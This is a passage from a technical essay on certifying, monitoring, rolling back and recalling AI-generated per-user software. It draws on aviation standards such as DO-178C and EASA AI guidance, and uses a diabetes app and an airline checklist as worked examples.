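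*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that trained neural networks break the chain from requirements to implementation, because no requirement explains any particular weight. It quotes an earlier study of neural networks in aviation, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A variant that AI generates for a user is ordinary code and so easier to trace, but its only requirement may be that user's vague request.

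*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the checklist issues its warning when the crew closes the page and either the flaps or the slats (panels on the front of the wing) are up. Four tests are enough for level A:

| Test | Closing the page | Flaps up | Slats up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
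| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

At level C, the tests must run every statement, and test 1 does that alone. At level B, each decision must also evaluate to both true and false, which takes tests 1 and 3. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's result by itself, which takes all four. Showing this for a decision with n conditions takes at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. If the tests don't run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

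Test coverage fails as a measure for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Coverage still works for code that a neural network has written, because that code has ordinary branches.

DO-178C also covers configuration management. The maker lists the exact source, compiler and settings in an index so that somebody can rebuild the program years later. After a version becomes a baseline, each change needs a request and an impact assessment, and the maker verifies the affected parts again.

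The process can be faster than its reputation suggests. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compared a traditional aerospace project with a similar one that worked in short cycles called sprints. The sprint project met the level A objectives with 76% less effort per requirement and less than half the defect density. The study covered only one project of each type, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the method. The sprint team also spent more effort on verification because it had to repeat parts of it in every sprint. Sprints usually last two to four weeks and produce one program, whereas the diabetes app gets 10,000 new variants a week.

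### Why the one-in-a-billion target applies to systems

Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic and gave each one an equal share:

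10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The target applies to an event, such as every cockpit display showing the wrong airspeed. Engineers can often meet the target by duplicating hardware. If two units fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for two computers that run the same code, because an input that makes one fail will make the other fail too. Testing can't confirm such a low failure rate for the code.

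DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate. Meeting the level A objectives is evidence of careful work, and engineers may not convert it into a probability for the safety calculation. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is, so something else in the system has to catch a fault in the code.

Even a sample of 3,000 variants with no failures is therefore of little use for the most critical functions, so the maker has to use variants only where their failure can't be catastrophic.

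### What an airline may change

*Option-selectable software* offers the least freedom. The manufacturer includes code for several approved configurations, and a setting selects one, much like a feature flag. The manufacturer must verify each configuration. It must also show that nobody can select an unapproved one by accident and that code for the unselected options won't run.

A *parameter data item* is a file that changes what a program does without changing the program's code. It might contain an aircraft's weight limits or determine which functions are active. The manufacturer can verify the file separately from the program if it has tested the program with the full range of permitted files, has shown that the program handles invalid files safely, and can check everything the file makes the program do.

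This resembles A2UI's division between a fixed renderer and the messages that specify what it draws. A new message would not require the renderer to be approved again. However, a parameter file has the same assurance level as the program that reads it, and every new file has to be verified. At 10,000 files a week, that verification has to be automated.

*User-modifiable software* is the part that airlines can change without review by the regulator or the manufacturer. Before approving it, the regulator needs evidence of the following:

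1. The modifiable part can't affect safety, whether or not the user changes it correctly.
2. Any software that protects the fixed part has the same assurance level as the function it protects.
3. The approved way of changing the modifiable part is the only way to change it.

Changes must also stay within the limits set during the original certification. The "user" is normally an airline, which takes over verification, quality assurance and configuration management for the software it writes.

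The first condition explains why no fresh review is necessary. Let b be the protected part, v a modification, and V the set of all modifications that a user could load. For ordinary software, the maker shows that b is safe with one particular v. For user-modifiable software, it shows that

Safe(b, v) for every v in V

and V includes modifications that are wrong. The evidence never depended on which modification the user would make, so a new one doesn't weaken it.

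But the same condition severely limits what a modification can be used for. If pilots relied on modifications for anything that mattered to safety, some faulty modification would endanger them, and the claim would be false. Only software that would qualify as level E can therefore be modified with complete freedom. In the diabetes app, a decorative background could meet this condition, but the weekly summary could not, because a patient who trusts a summary that omits low readings may come to harm.

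Programs with different assurance levels often share a computer. *Partitioning* prevents a fault in one from spreading to another. Each program gets its own memory and share of processor time, and none may take over another's devices. For example, the operating system might divide every 100 milliseconds into 60 for the flight displays, 20 for alerts and 20 for the checklist. If the checklist gets stuck in an endless loop, it uses up only its own 20 milliseconds, and the other programs still run on time.

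The software that enforces the partitions needs an assurance level at least as high as that of any program it separates. Multicore processors make partitioning harder because programs on different cores compete for the same memory and can slow one another down.

Partitioning also doesn't affect what a pilot does after reading the screen. A note that reads "Flaps not needed today" can't corrupt the flight computer, but the pilot may believe it and act on it.

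### Qualifying a tool or verifying its output

DO-178C and a companion standard, DO-330, also apply to the tools that makers use to write and check software. A tool needs *qualification* if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Of the five tool qualification levels (TQLs), TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
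|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies omitting another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, so it could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 requires roughly what level A requires of flight software, including detailed requirements and code that traces back to them. Nobody could supply these for a large language model with billions of weights, even if deterministic inference made its output repeatable. Qualification covers only one version of a tool in one use, so the maker would have to reassess the generator after every model update.

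The other option is to verify the output. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied this principle to AI tools used by approved organisations. It stated that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Where safety depends on output that nobody has verified in this way, EASA would have the tool qualified, more or less strictly according to the risk. The paper is a discussion document rather than a rule, but DO-178C already treats ordinary tools this way. This approach gives makers a way to use a generator that they could never qualify.

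At level C, "fully" would require the maker to show that each variant the code generator produces meets its requirements, trace its code and cover every statement with tests. A type check and 20 tests would not be enough. "Independently" rules out a generator that approves its own tests, and perhaps a second language model that makes the same mistakes.

If a program verifies the generator's output and nobody checks that program's results, the checker must be qualified instead of the generator. This benefits the maker, which at TQL-5 mainly has to state what the checker must do, show that it does so in its intended setting, and control its version. A checker with a few hundred lines of exact rules could meet those requirements.

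EASA's guidance on machine learning treats training in a similar way. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, makers have to qualify the training environment only if they claim credit for it. EASA prefers evidence about the finished, fixed model.

### AI rules for aircraft at the end of 2026

A generator that runs on the ground is a tool if somebody verifies everything it writes. One that runs on the aircraft is airborne AI, for which regulators are still writing the rules. Most of those rules concern models trained for one job, such as recognising a runway, but an onboard generator would have to stay within the same limits.

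EASA's concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 02) is non-binding guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's decision to accept, at first, only applications whose AI parts contain no level A or B items. Makers must also have trained those parts offline (before they enter service) by supervised learning (from labelled examples). A maker can't claim a lower level for a model just because it is a small part of a larger system.

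In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed AI specifications in response to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's position that certified systems may not learn during operation. Makers have to retrain them offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change. Comments on the proposal closed in March, and EASA had not responded by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

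EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. This issue extends the paper to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Engineers can finish that training before delivery, so covering it does not mean that models may keep learning in flight, and EASA's announcement does not mention allowing this.

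The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, is narrower. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised models that don't adapt in service, up to level C. Makers can't use the standard if a safety assessment calls for a higher level. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The planned publication date of June 2026 has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

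| Document | Status | Limit on criticality | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 | Guidance | No level A or B items | Excluded |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Excludes at least catastrophic failures | Not permitted |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Limits remain for some models and failures | No permission announced |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Up to level C | Excluded |

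The 2024 exclusion of levels A and B may not last. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation site, reports that NPA 2025-07 excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If this replaces the 2024 exclusion, some level B systems could become eligible. The summary also lists other exclusions, including hybrid AI with a high safety impact and AI verification tools without independent human checks. The exclusion of those tools would stop a maker from relying on a language model alone to check its software.

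The proposal is not final, so the 2024 limit probably still describes what EASA would accept. Even if EASA relaxes it, makers would have no agreed method for verifying machine learning above level C, because ED-324 stops at that level. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) concludes from earlier work that standard verification is insufficient for machine learning above level C.

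According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03, the proposal could lower the required assurance by one level for AI that makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. It could also allow off-the-shelf language models, within strict limits on criticality. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system and that black-box systems are unsuitable.

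The pilots' argument is stronger for per-user software. An average safety benefit across all users would not help a pilot who received a faulty variant. That benefit would also be hard to measure, since each generated program is new.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in operation. The first approvals will be for learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. The company and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed to approve the network at level D, since the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation.

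A code generator doesn't fit neatly into either category. If its weights are frozen, it is learned AI, but it can still give an aircraft a new program every day. Learning systems are hard to approve because they may behave in ways that nobody has examined. Freezing a generator's weights doesn't solve that problem, so regulators would need to ask whether the running program, as well as the model, can change after approval.

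### Monitors with a simple backup

NASA has worked on this problem with flight controls that adapt during flight, for example when part of a wing is damaged. In the 2000s, it flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the controls in response to simulated failures. Engineers wanted such controllers to cope with damage they had not foreseen, so they couldn't test every response beforehand.

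In 2008, the NASA researcher Stephen Jacklin reviewed what certifying adaptive controllers would require. Commercial aircraft already used a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling, in which a controller changes its settings with flight conditions such as speed and altitude. Engineers choose these settings in advance and can test them. Jacklin found no agreed process for certifying controllers that learn, and too few methods for showing that they would remain stable or perform well in unusual conditions.

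A *run-time monitor* lets engineers use such a controller without proving that it always works. The monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches control to a simple backup before that state becomes dangerous. Engineers have verified the backup in the ordinary way. This design is often called a simplex architecture.

The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover. Suppose an aircraft is descending at speed v. If the backup takes t seconds to respond and then pulls up with acceleration a, the aircraft loses a height of

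h = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

before it stops descending. At 20 metres per second, with a one-second delay and an acceleration of 5 m/s², it loses 20 + 40 = 60 metres. A monitor that waits until the aircraft is 50 metres above the ground is too late, however good the backup is. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which NASA helped to develop, works on this principle with a human pilot in place of the adaptive controller.

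Under DO-178C, monitoring a function can lower the assurance level it needs. The monitor must meet the level required for the worst failure it protects against, and no single fault may disable both the function and the monitor. The monitored function then needs only the level for a loss of the function, which is often lower than the level for a wrong result that is trusted.

Christensen and colleagues studied a related design for collision avoidance. They started from ACAS X, which chooses its advice from tables that need hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, while a current flight-management computer may have 512 MB of memory. The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce two simplified, open-source versions of the tables. They then tested the networks on every entry and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In operation, a check module searches these exceptions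 first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

The best configurations reproduced at least 97% of the table entries without the exceptions, which corrected the rest. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Its guarantee covers only the exact points in the tables, not the values between them.

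This works because the researchers knew the right answer for every entry before they started. Unlike an aircraft checklist, a generated screen usually has no reference answers.

### A checklist display for each pilot

Suppose an airline wants to regenerate its electronic checklist for each pilot. One pilot needs larger text, another has trouble distinguishing red from green, and a third is new to the aircraft and wants more space between groups of items. The airline has 5,000 pilots, and each gets a new display once a week.

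A missed checklist item can be disastrous. In 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed after taking off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, killing 156 people. The crew had not done the taxi checklist, and the separate take-off warning had no power. Suppose the manufacturer's safety assessment rates a misleading checklist as hazardous (level B), but a missing one as minor (level D) because the crew also carries a paper copy. A real assessment might rate them differently.

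The simplest safe version is a set of options. Four text sizes, three spacings and two colour schemes give 24 combinations, all of which the manufacturer can test before delivery. This might satisfy most pilots without the need for a generator.

For more variety, the generator could write a layout file for a fixed renderer. The protected part would contain the approved wording and order, the record of completed items, and the flap warning. The generator would run on the ground, and a checker would accept a file only if it met rules such as these:

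- Every approved item appears exactly once, in the approved order.
- The file refers to each item by number, and the renderer supplies the wording.
- Text is no smaller than the approved minimum.
- Red and amber appear only in alerts.
- If the list continues on another page, the screen shows this clearly.

Because the approved checklist is a complete reference, the checker can compare every item with it. The checker can also calculate whether all the items fit in the window. A window 600 pixels high holds 12 items at 50 pixels each but only eight at 75 pixels, so at the larger size the last four move to a second page. The protected part must then keep the checklist open until the crew has completed all 12 items, because if the layout controlled when the checklist closed, it could close after eight.

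The airline would need different evidence for each part:

| Part | Evidence it needs | What happens when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer, approved items and flap warning | Level B | The manufacturer analyses and verifies the change |
| Layout file | Verification as level B parameter data | The checker examines every new file |
| Checker | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its result replaces other steps | The manufacturer reassesses its qualification |
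| Generator on the ground | No qualification if verification of its output is full and independent | The checker still examines everything it writes |
| Decorative background | Proof that no background can affect the checklist | Nobody has to review it |

Only the last row fits the provision for user-modifiable software. Even a panel of reminders would fail, because the generator could write a misleading note about the flaps. A background passes only if the protected part controls the contrast and draws the checklist on top of it.

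A run-time monitor could protect against faults that appear after the check. If the screen doesn't finish drawing within half a second, or the renderer leaves out an item, the monitor would switch to the standard checklist. The protected part has to pass its record of completed items to the standard display so that the crew doesn't have to start again.

If each variant were free code instead of a layout file, the monitor might reduce the variant's level from B to D, because a wrong page would become a missing one. But level D still has 26 objectives, so 260,000 variants a year would require up to 6.8 million results, although variants could share some, such as the development plan.

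The airline should generate the file before departure and lock it for the flight. Running the generator on board would make it airborne AI, and EASA's 2024 limit would exclude it if it were part of a level B function. The crew could also lose their place if the layout changed while they were using the checklist.

These checks examine one display at a time, but airliners normally have two pilots, one reading out each checklist item and the other confirming it. If the captain's page has eight items and the first officer's has 12, "finish this page" means something different to each of them, even though both displays passed the checker. The airline should use one shared layout whenever the crew runs a checklist together, and keep the personal versions for study and preparation before the flight.

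## Detecting, rolling back and repairing faulty variants

Some faulty variants will get past both the checker and the samples. The company then has to notice them in use, return patients to something safe, and find other variants with the same fault. Companies that make ordinary software can do this quickly because thousands of people run the same version.

### Staged release when each version has one user

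In a *staged release*, a company first gives a new version to a small share of users, called the *canary*, and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. The users who keep the old version are the *control*. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If the canary receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail before the company withdraws the version.

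*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has automated the decision to continue or withdraw a change. At each stage, a program compares measures such as the error rate between machines that have the change and matched machines that don't. If the comparison looks bad, most of Meta's production systems automatically go back to the old version.

A single user produces too little data for a canary release to detect faults reliably. Suppose 1% of the diabetes app's reminders normally fail to appear, and version 4.2 raises this to 3%. If 500 patients each get 21 reminders a week, they will miss about 315 out of 10,500 instead of 105, which is easy to notice. But the nurse with her own variant gets only 21. She has a 19% chance of missing at least one at the normal rate and a 47% chance at the faulty rate, so one missed reminder is weak evidence of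 a fault, and a week without one is even weaker evidence that the variant works properly. She has a new variant by the next week, before more evidence can accumulate. Meta's engineers can skip checks on the smallest canaries because those also produce too little data.

Comparing the nurse's week with her previous one doesn't help much. Google warns that before-and-after comparisons are risky because so much else changes, and this nurse may have switched from day shifts to night shifts. Some faults are also slow to appear. A memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, may crash one device within minutes and another after hours, according to *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026).

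The company can still stage changes to the things that patients share. It could give a new model version or new instructions to 500 patients and compare their missed reminders, crashes and corrected entries with everyone else's. The shared base has to count these, since a variant that fails to send a reminder won't record the failure. This comparison finds faults that affect many people, but if only five of the 500 work nights, a fault in night-shift reminders will barely change the totals. Google also advises running one canary at a time. If the base, the generator and the catalogue each need a week-long canary, each can change only once every three weeks.

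For a single variant, a rehearsal is more useful. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) deals with a similar problem in robots. A web service can split its traffic between two versions, but a robot has only one body, so the new version runs in a simulator alongside the old one. The diabetes app could likewise replay the patient's last week of meals and readings to both variants and compare the reminders. The tool Diffy compares two versions of a web service this way, but *FIRE* (2026) points out that comparing responses does not isolate the test copy's calls to other systems. A variant could send the clinic a real message during a rehearsal, so the base has to discard everything the test copy would save or send.

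False alarms also affect patients, because a check that wrongly rejects 1% of good variants would take away 100 patients' new screens every week. KL and colleagues found that engineers stop investigating alarms that are usually false. Over a year, better measurement, tools and default checks cut Meta's false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Most teams had never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults was more effective than helping individual teams write their own.

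### Finding what the failures have in common

When a patient reports a fault, the company should first repeat her steps on the standard screen with the same base. If the standard screen fails too, the fault is probably in the base and affects all 10,000 patients. If only her variant fails, engineers can look for its earliest ancestor with the fault. With 52 weekly variants, they can test the middle one, rule out half, and repeat, which takes at most six tests. This works only if the fault persisted once it appeared.

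To find other affected patients, engineers can use the version records to measure how much more common a feature is among failures than among variants in general:

lift = share of failing variants with the feature ÷ share of all variants with the feature

For the missed reminders, the new instructions of 3 June have a lift of 90% ÷ 20% = 4.5. Suppose that 34 of the 40 patients also use a component that reads a work rota, but only 300 patients overall do. The lift is 85% ÷ 3%, or about 28, so the rota component is a better place to start. With 200 features to compare, about ten will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so engineers should confirm each lead by reproducing the failure.

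Free code may have no named components to count, but if it crashes, it can leave a *stack trace*, which lists the functions that were running. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn stack traces and memory-error reports into vectors, then grouped crashes whose vectors were close together. On more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, this method grouped crashes better than hand-written rules for comparing traces.

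GPTrace may work less well on variants, because a generator may give the same faulty function a different name for each patient. In the study, all the crashes from one program came from the same code, so a bug left similar function names in the stack traces each time. GPTrace also chooses fewer groups when several groupings look acceptable, because a bug hidden in the wrong group will probably surface again after engineers fix the others. That is sensible when developers are testing a program, but in a medical app the bug may harm somebody when it resurfaces. A false "Now" label also leaves no stack trace for GPTrace to group.

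### Rolling back one variant

Suppose engineers have traced a fault to the nurse's current variant. Rolling it back takes five steps:

1. The company chooses a target. Last week's variant is the most familiar, but it came from the same generator and may have the same fault. The standard screen that FDA authorised is safer.
2. The base stops the faulty variant. It keeps any half-entered meal and cancels the reminders that the variant has scheduled with the phone, which would otherwise go on arriving.
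3. The base restores the old code and checks its digest. It also runs the current checker on it, because the rules or the nurse's treatment may have changed since.
4. The company restores or converts the data that the variant saved.
5. Somebody deals with anything the variant has already caused, such as a wrong message to the clinic.

If a patient may have taken a wrong dose, the company should contact her before doing any of this.

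Airlines recently carried out a large-scale software rollback. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the pilots. To address a susceptibility that a software update had introduced in one of the onboard computers, EASA required airlines, from 29 November, to replace version L104 of that computer with L103+ before each affected aircraft's next flight. Airlines could first fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where they could do the work. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected and that the software fix essentially reversed the update and took a few hours at most.

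EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) also forbids airlines from reinstalling L104 on those aircraft. The diabetes company needs the same rule for its generator, which might otherwise write the faulty screen again. To enforce it, the company needs a test that fails whenever the fault is present, however the generator has written the code. Blocking the old digest isn't enough, because the rewritten code would have a different digest.

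### When the old code misreads the new data

Rolling back the code but not the data can be more dangerous than leaving the faulty variant running. The permitted scope forbids variants from altering glucose readings, but suppose the company made an exception for readings that patients type in from a separate meter. One patient uses mmol/L, so her variant saved her readings in that unit. The old code would treat those numbers as mg/dL and, because 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, her glucose would appear about 18 times lower than it was.

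The variant reads its own numbers correctly. After the rollback, the old code finds a stored value of 10, which means 180 mg/dL, and treats it as 10 mg/dL. The low-glucose warning sounds, and the patient may eat sugar when her glucose is already high. If she is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, the calculator gives

60 ÷ 10 + (10 − 120) ÷ 30 ≈ 2.3 units

instead of 8. A similar confusion led Roche to recall some of its Accu-Chek Guide meters in May 2024, after three customers reported that they displayed the wrong unit. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Roche Diabetes Care, Inc., AccuChek Guide Meter* (2024) warns that users could read their glucose as about 18 times too low and repeatedly eat carbohydrate to correct it.

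Multiplying every stored reading by 18 would be worse. Readings from before the faulty variant are already in mg/dL, so 180 would become 3,240, and the correction term alone would come to 104 units of insulin. Engineers could use size to tell which unit a reading is in, because 40 to 400 mg/dL corresponds to 2.2 to 22.2 mmol/L and the two ranges don't overlap. But this fails for values calculated from readings, since a stored rise of 5 could mean a trivial 5 mg/dL or 5 mmol/L, which is a steep 90 mg/dL.

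Restoring yesterday's database would correct the units but erase the record of today's lunchtime injection. If the patient sees no dose in the log and injects another 8 units, the second dose could lower her glucose by as much as 240 mg/dL.

The company should therefore keep the new records and convert them:

1. Stop all writing to the log, and save a copy of it.
2. Use the program ID to find the readings that the faulty variant saved.
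3. Add a converted copy of each reading with its unit, keep the original, and mark it as converted. Without the mark, someone who runs the conversion twice will multiply the reading by 324.
4. Recalculate the averages, charts and alerts that used those readings.
5. Compare a few results with the meter's own memory, then start the old code.

Repairing readings saved by a faulty variant depends on each reading carrying the ID of the program that saved it. A recall of hospital glucose meters shows what can happen otherwise. If a nurse opened the screen of past results while Nova Biomedical's StatStrip meter was still sending new ones, the meter could send wrong results to the hospital's records. Nova corrected the software, but FDA's *Glucose and Glucose/Ketone Meter Correction* reports that finding and fixing the wrong results already there is "likely not possible".

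The simplest way to prevent this is for the base to store the unit with every value and reject any value without one. More generally, a variant could add fields to the records but never change what an existing field means, so that the previous variant can always read the records.

### Tools that restore code and data together

App builders such as Replit and RapidNative let people create whole programs by describing them to an AI. Users experiment constantly, so these products need a good undo feature. *Inside RapidNative's Version History* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that one prompt might create three files, delete two and rewrite six others that refer to the new ones. Undoing only some of these changes would break the app, so RapidNative treats everything the model produced for one prompt as a single change.

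The database often changes along with the code. In *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*, Landgraf and Soto (2025) have the app builder save a snapshot of the database after every change the agent makes, and restore the matching snapshot whenever the user returns to an earlier version. Neon, the database company behind the method, stores only what has changed since the previous state, so a snapshot doesn't require a full copy. Dyad, another app builder, records a database timestamp with each saved version of the code. Users can also open an old version with a separate preview copy of the database, so they can try it without changing their current data (Chen, 2025, *Building Versioning for AI-Generated Apps*).

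These tools have limits that matter for patients. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a rollback that returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to the same moment but doesn't change the production database. The owner has to restore production data separately, normally within seven days, and can't return to the later data afterwards. Dyad's method also discards everything that came after the chosen moment. Chen expects snapshots to remove that limitation.

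Losing an afternoon of test data is usually acceptable when someone is trying out designs, but not when the data are a patient's insulin records. The diabetes company could use snapshots for layouts and preferences and convert clinical records by the slower method. It also has to be able to restore one person's data alone. Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent* describes platforms that give each user a separate database. If all 10,000 patients shared one database, restoring it to repair one patient's records from Tuesday would erase everyone else's records from that day.

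### Actions that nobody can undo

Some effects lie outside any database. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step of a long transaction with a *compensating transaction* that counteracts it. For example, an airline can cancel a booking, although it can't change the fact that the booking was made. Compensation works for some of the diabetes app's mistakes.

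| What the faulty variant caused | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| An order for too many test strips | Cancel it or accept a return |
| A wrong weekly summary sent to the clinic | Send a correction and ask the clinic to confirm that it has read it |
| A change of treatment based on that summary | Ask the doctor to review the decision |
| An injection of 10 units instead of 8 | Alert the patient and a clinician, since no software can remove the insulin |

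The company can make some actions reversible by delaying them. For example, the base can hold a new variant's orders and summaries for an hour and discard them if a fault appears. It can't delay a dose that long, so dosing has to stay in the base.

### Repairing the other variants

Restoring the nurse's old screen does not help the other 299 patients whose variants read a rota. *Canary Release*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, advises companies to keep as few versions in use as possible, but a generator creates many. The company can repair all the affected variants in three ways.

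**Patching the shared base** is best when the fault is in the base or the base can block it. If the shared rota reader mishandles midnight, one patch fixes all 300 affected variants. Some variants may depend on the old behaviour, so the company should first run all 10,000 current variants through the checker with the patched base. At one second each, that takes less than three hours. Patching the base can't correct a mistake in a variant's own code.

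The company could instead regenerate every affected variant. It has to correct the generator first, or the new code may repeat the fault, as ChatGPT's rebuilt coffee timer did. Regeneration can also break parts that worked. If one in 1,000 regenerated variants has a new fault, replacing all 10,000 introduces about ten. The company should therefore replace only the affected variants, in stages, and ask the generator to change as little as possible.

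The third approach is Differ's proposal to merge intent instead of code. In the talk that AI Engineer published, ten Teije suggests that users don't need the same code as long as their programs reach the same goal. This would avoid merge conflicts like the ones NanoClaw's users face.

Intentions can conflict as well. Suppose the nurse asked for a reminder before every meal on her rota, and a new safety rule forbids two injection reminders within two hours. On some night shifts, her meals are 90 minutes apart, so the system can't satisfy both intentions, even though no lines of code conflict. A merging algorithm would have to detect this and determine which intention takes priority. It would also need to test whether the new program achieves the old goal, and to preserve things the nurse relies on but never asked for, such as the position of a button.

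RapidNative already stores users' requests separately from the resulting files. Such a record would supply the intentions, but Differ hasn't explained how to combine them with a changed base. Until somebody does, merging intent amounts to regenerating the software from a better record of users' requests, and the company should check the result as strictly as any other regenerated version.

### Security fixes for copied code

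A security flaw is harder to repair when the generator has copied the flawed code. Suppose the base has a component that displays recipes from other patients, and a malicious recipe can use it to read the meal log. Variants that call the component receive the fix with the next patch. But the generator may also have copied the component's 20 flawed lines into 800 other variants under different names. Tools that look for vulnerable libraries usually match names and version numbers, which copied code may lack.

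The company can search its records for variants that the generator wrote after reading the component, and search the stored code for the same structure. A better test is to give every current variant a recipe containing a harmless version of the attack and see whether it works. This finds the flaw however the code is written, as long as the test reaches the part that displays recipes. In the meantime, the base can block the affected variants from accessing the meal log.

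None of this reaches copies that users keep and modify themselves. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, thinks more software may spread this way. A code repository could serve as a template that users adapt with their own coding agents, with many experimental branches alongside the stable one. He also argues that documentation should help those agents understand how to change the system. Security notices could likewise include a test for the flaw and an example of corrected code. An agent could then find the flaw in a program the maintainers have never seen, though the owner would still have to run the agent.

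### Naming what to recall

People must be able to tell from a recall whether they have the faulty product. US rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require a manufacturer that reports a correction to give the device's unique device identifier, or details such as its model and lot or serial number. Roche listed serial numbers, and Nova listed every software version from v0.0.13.10 to v0.0.13.44. EASA identified the affected A320 computers by two part numbers.

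For the diabetes app, a condition such as "every variant that reads a rota and that the generator wrote under the instructions of 3 June" would be a more useful way to identify affected variants than the base's version number, which covers all 10,000 patients, or a list of 300 digests, which covers only the variants engineers have already found. The company can apply the condition to its records and find affected variants that nobody has complained about. If the records are incomplete, it should widen the condition, perhaps to everything the generator wrote after 3 June, and accept that some patients will lose a screen that works.

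Patients can't be expected to compare 64-character digests, so the app should compare them and display the notice. Roche asked customers to check the unit shown on their meter and gave them a web page where they could enter the meter's serial number. The diabetes company would need a similar page for people whose phones had been offline.

The notice must also define an acceptable replacement. EASA accepts L103+ or any later unaffected computer that is eligible under Airbus's instructions. The company could similarly accept the standard screen or any variant that passes a named version of the checker. This leaves room for personalisation but makes the checker's new rule as important as the repair.

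### One fault in every copy

Per-user variation might seem to offer some protection against a fault that affects everyone at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Although this was less than 1% of all Windows devices, the outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

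The update contained data rather than code, and told a fixed program on each computer which patterns of activity to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for one kind of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier tests and updates had not exposed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. The new update had a specific condition there, so the program tried to read a 21st value past the end of the list and crashed Windows. A validator had passed the update because its checks assumed that the program would supply all 21 values.

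A2UI messages and checklist layouts work similarly, with fixed code interpreting a data file. The checker could approve a message using one catalogue while the renderer uses another, so the company should also test messages with the actual renderer. It should release data in stages, as well as code. CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, and extended the practice to its data updates after the outage. It also checked whether any other definition had the wrong number of fields, and a company that finds one bad variant should likewise check its other variants for the same fault.

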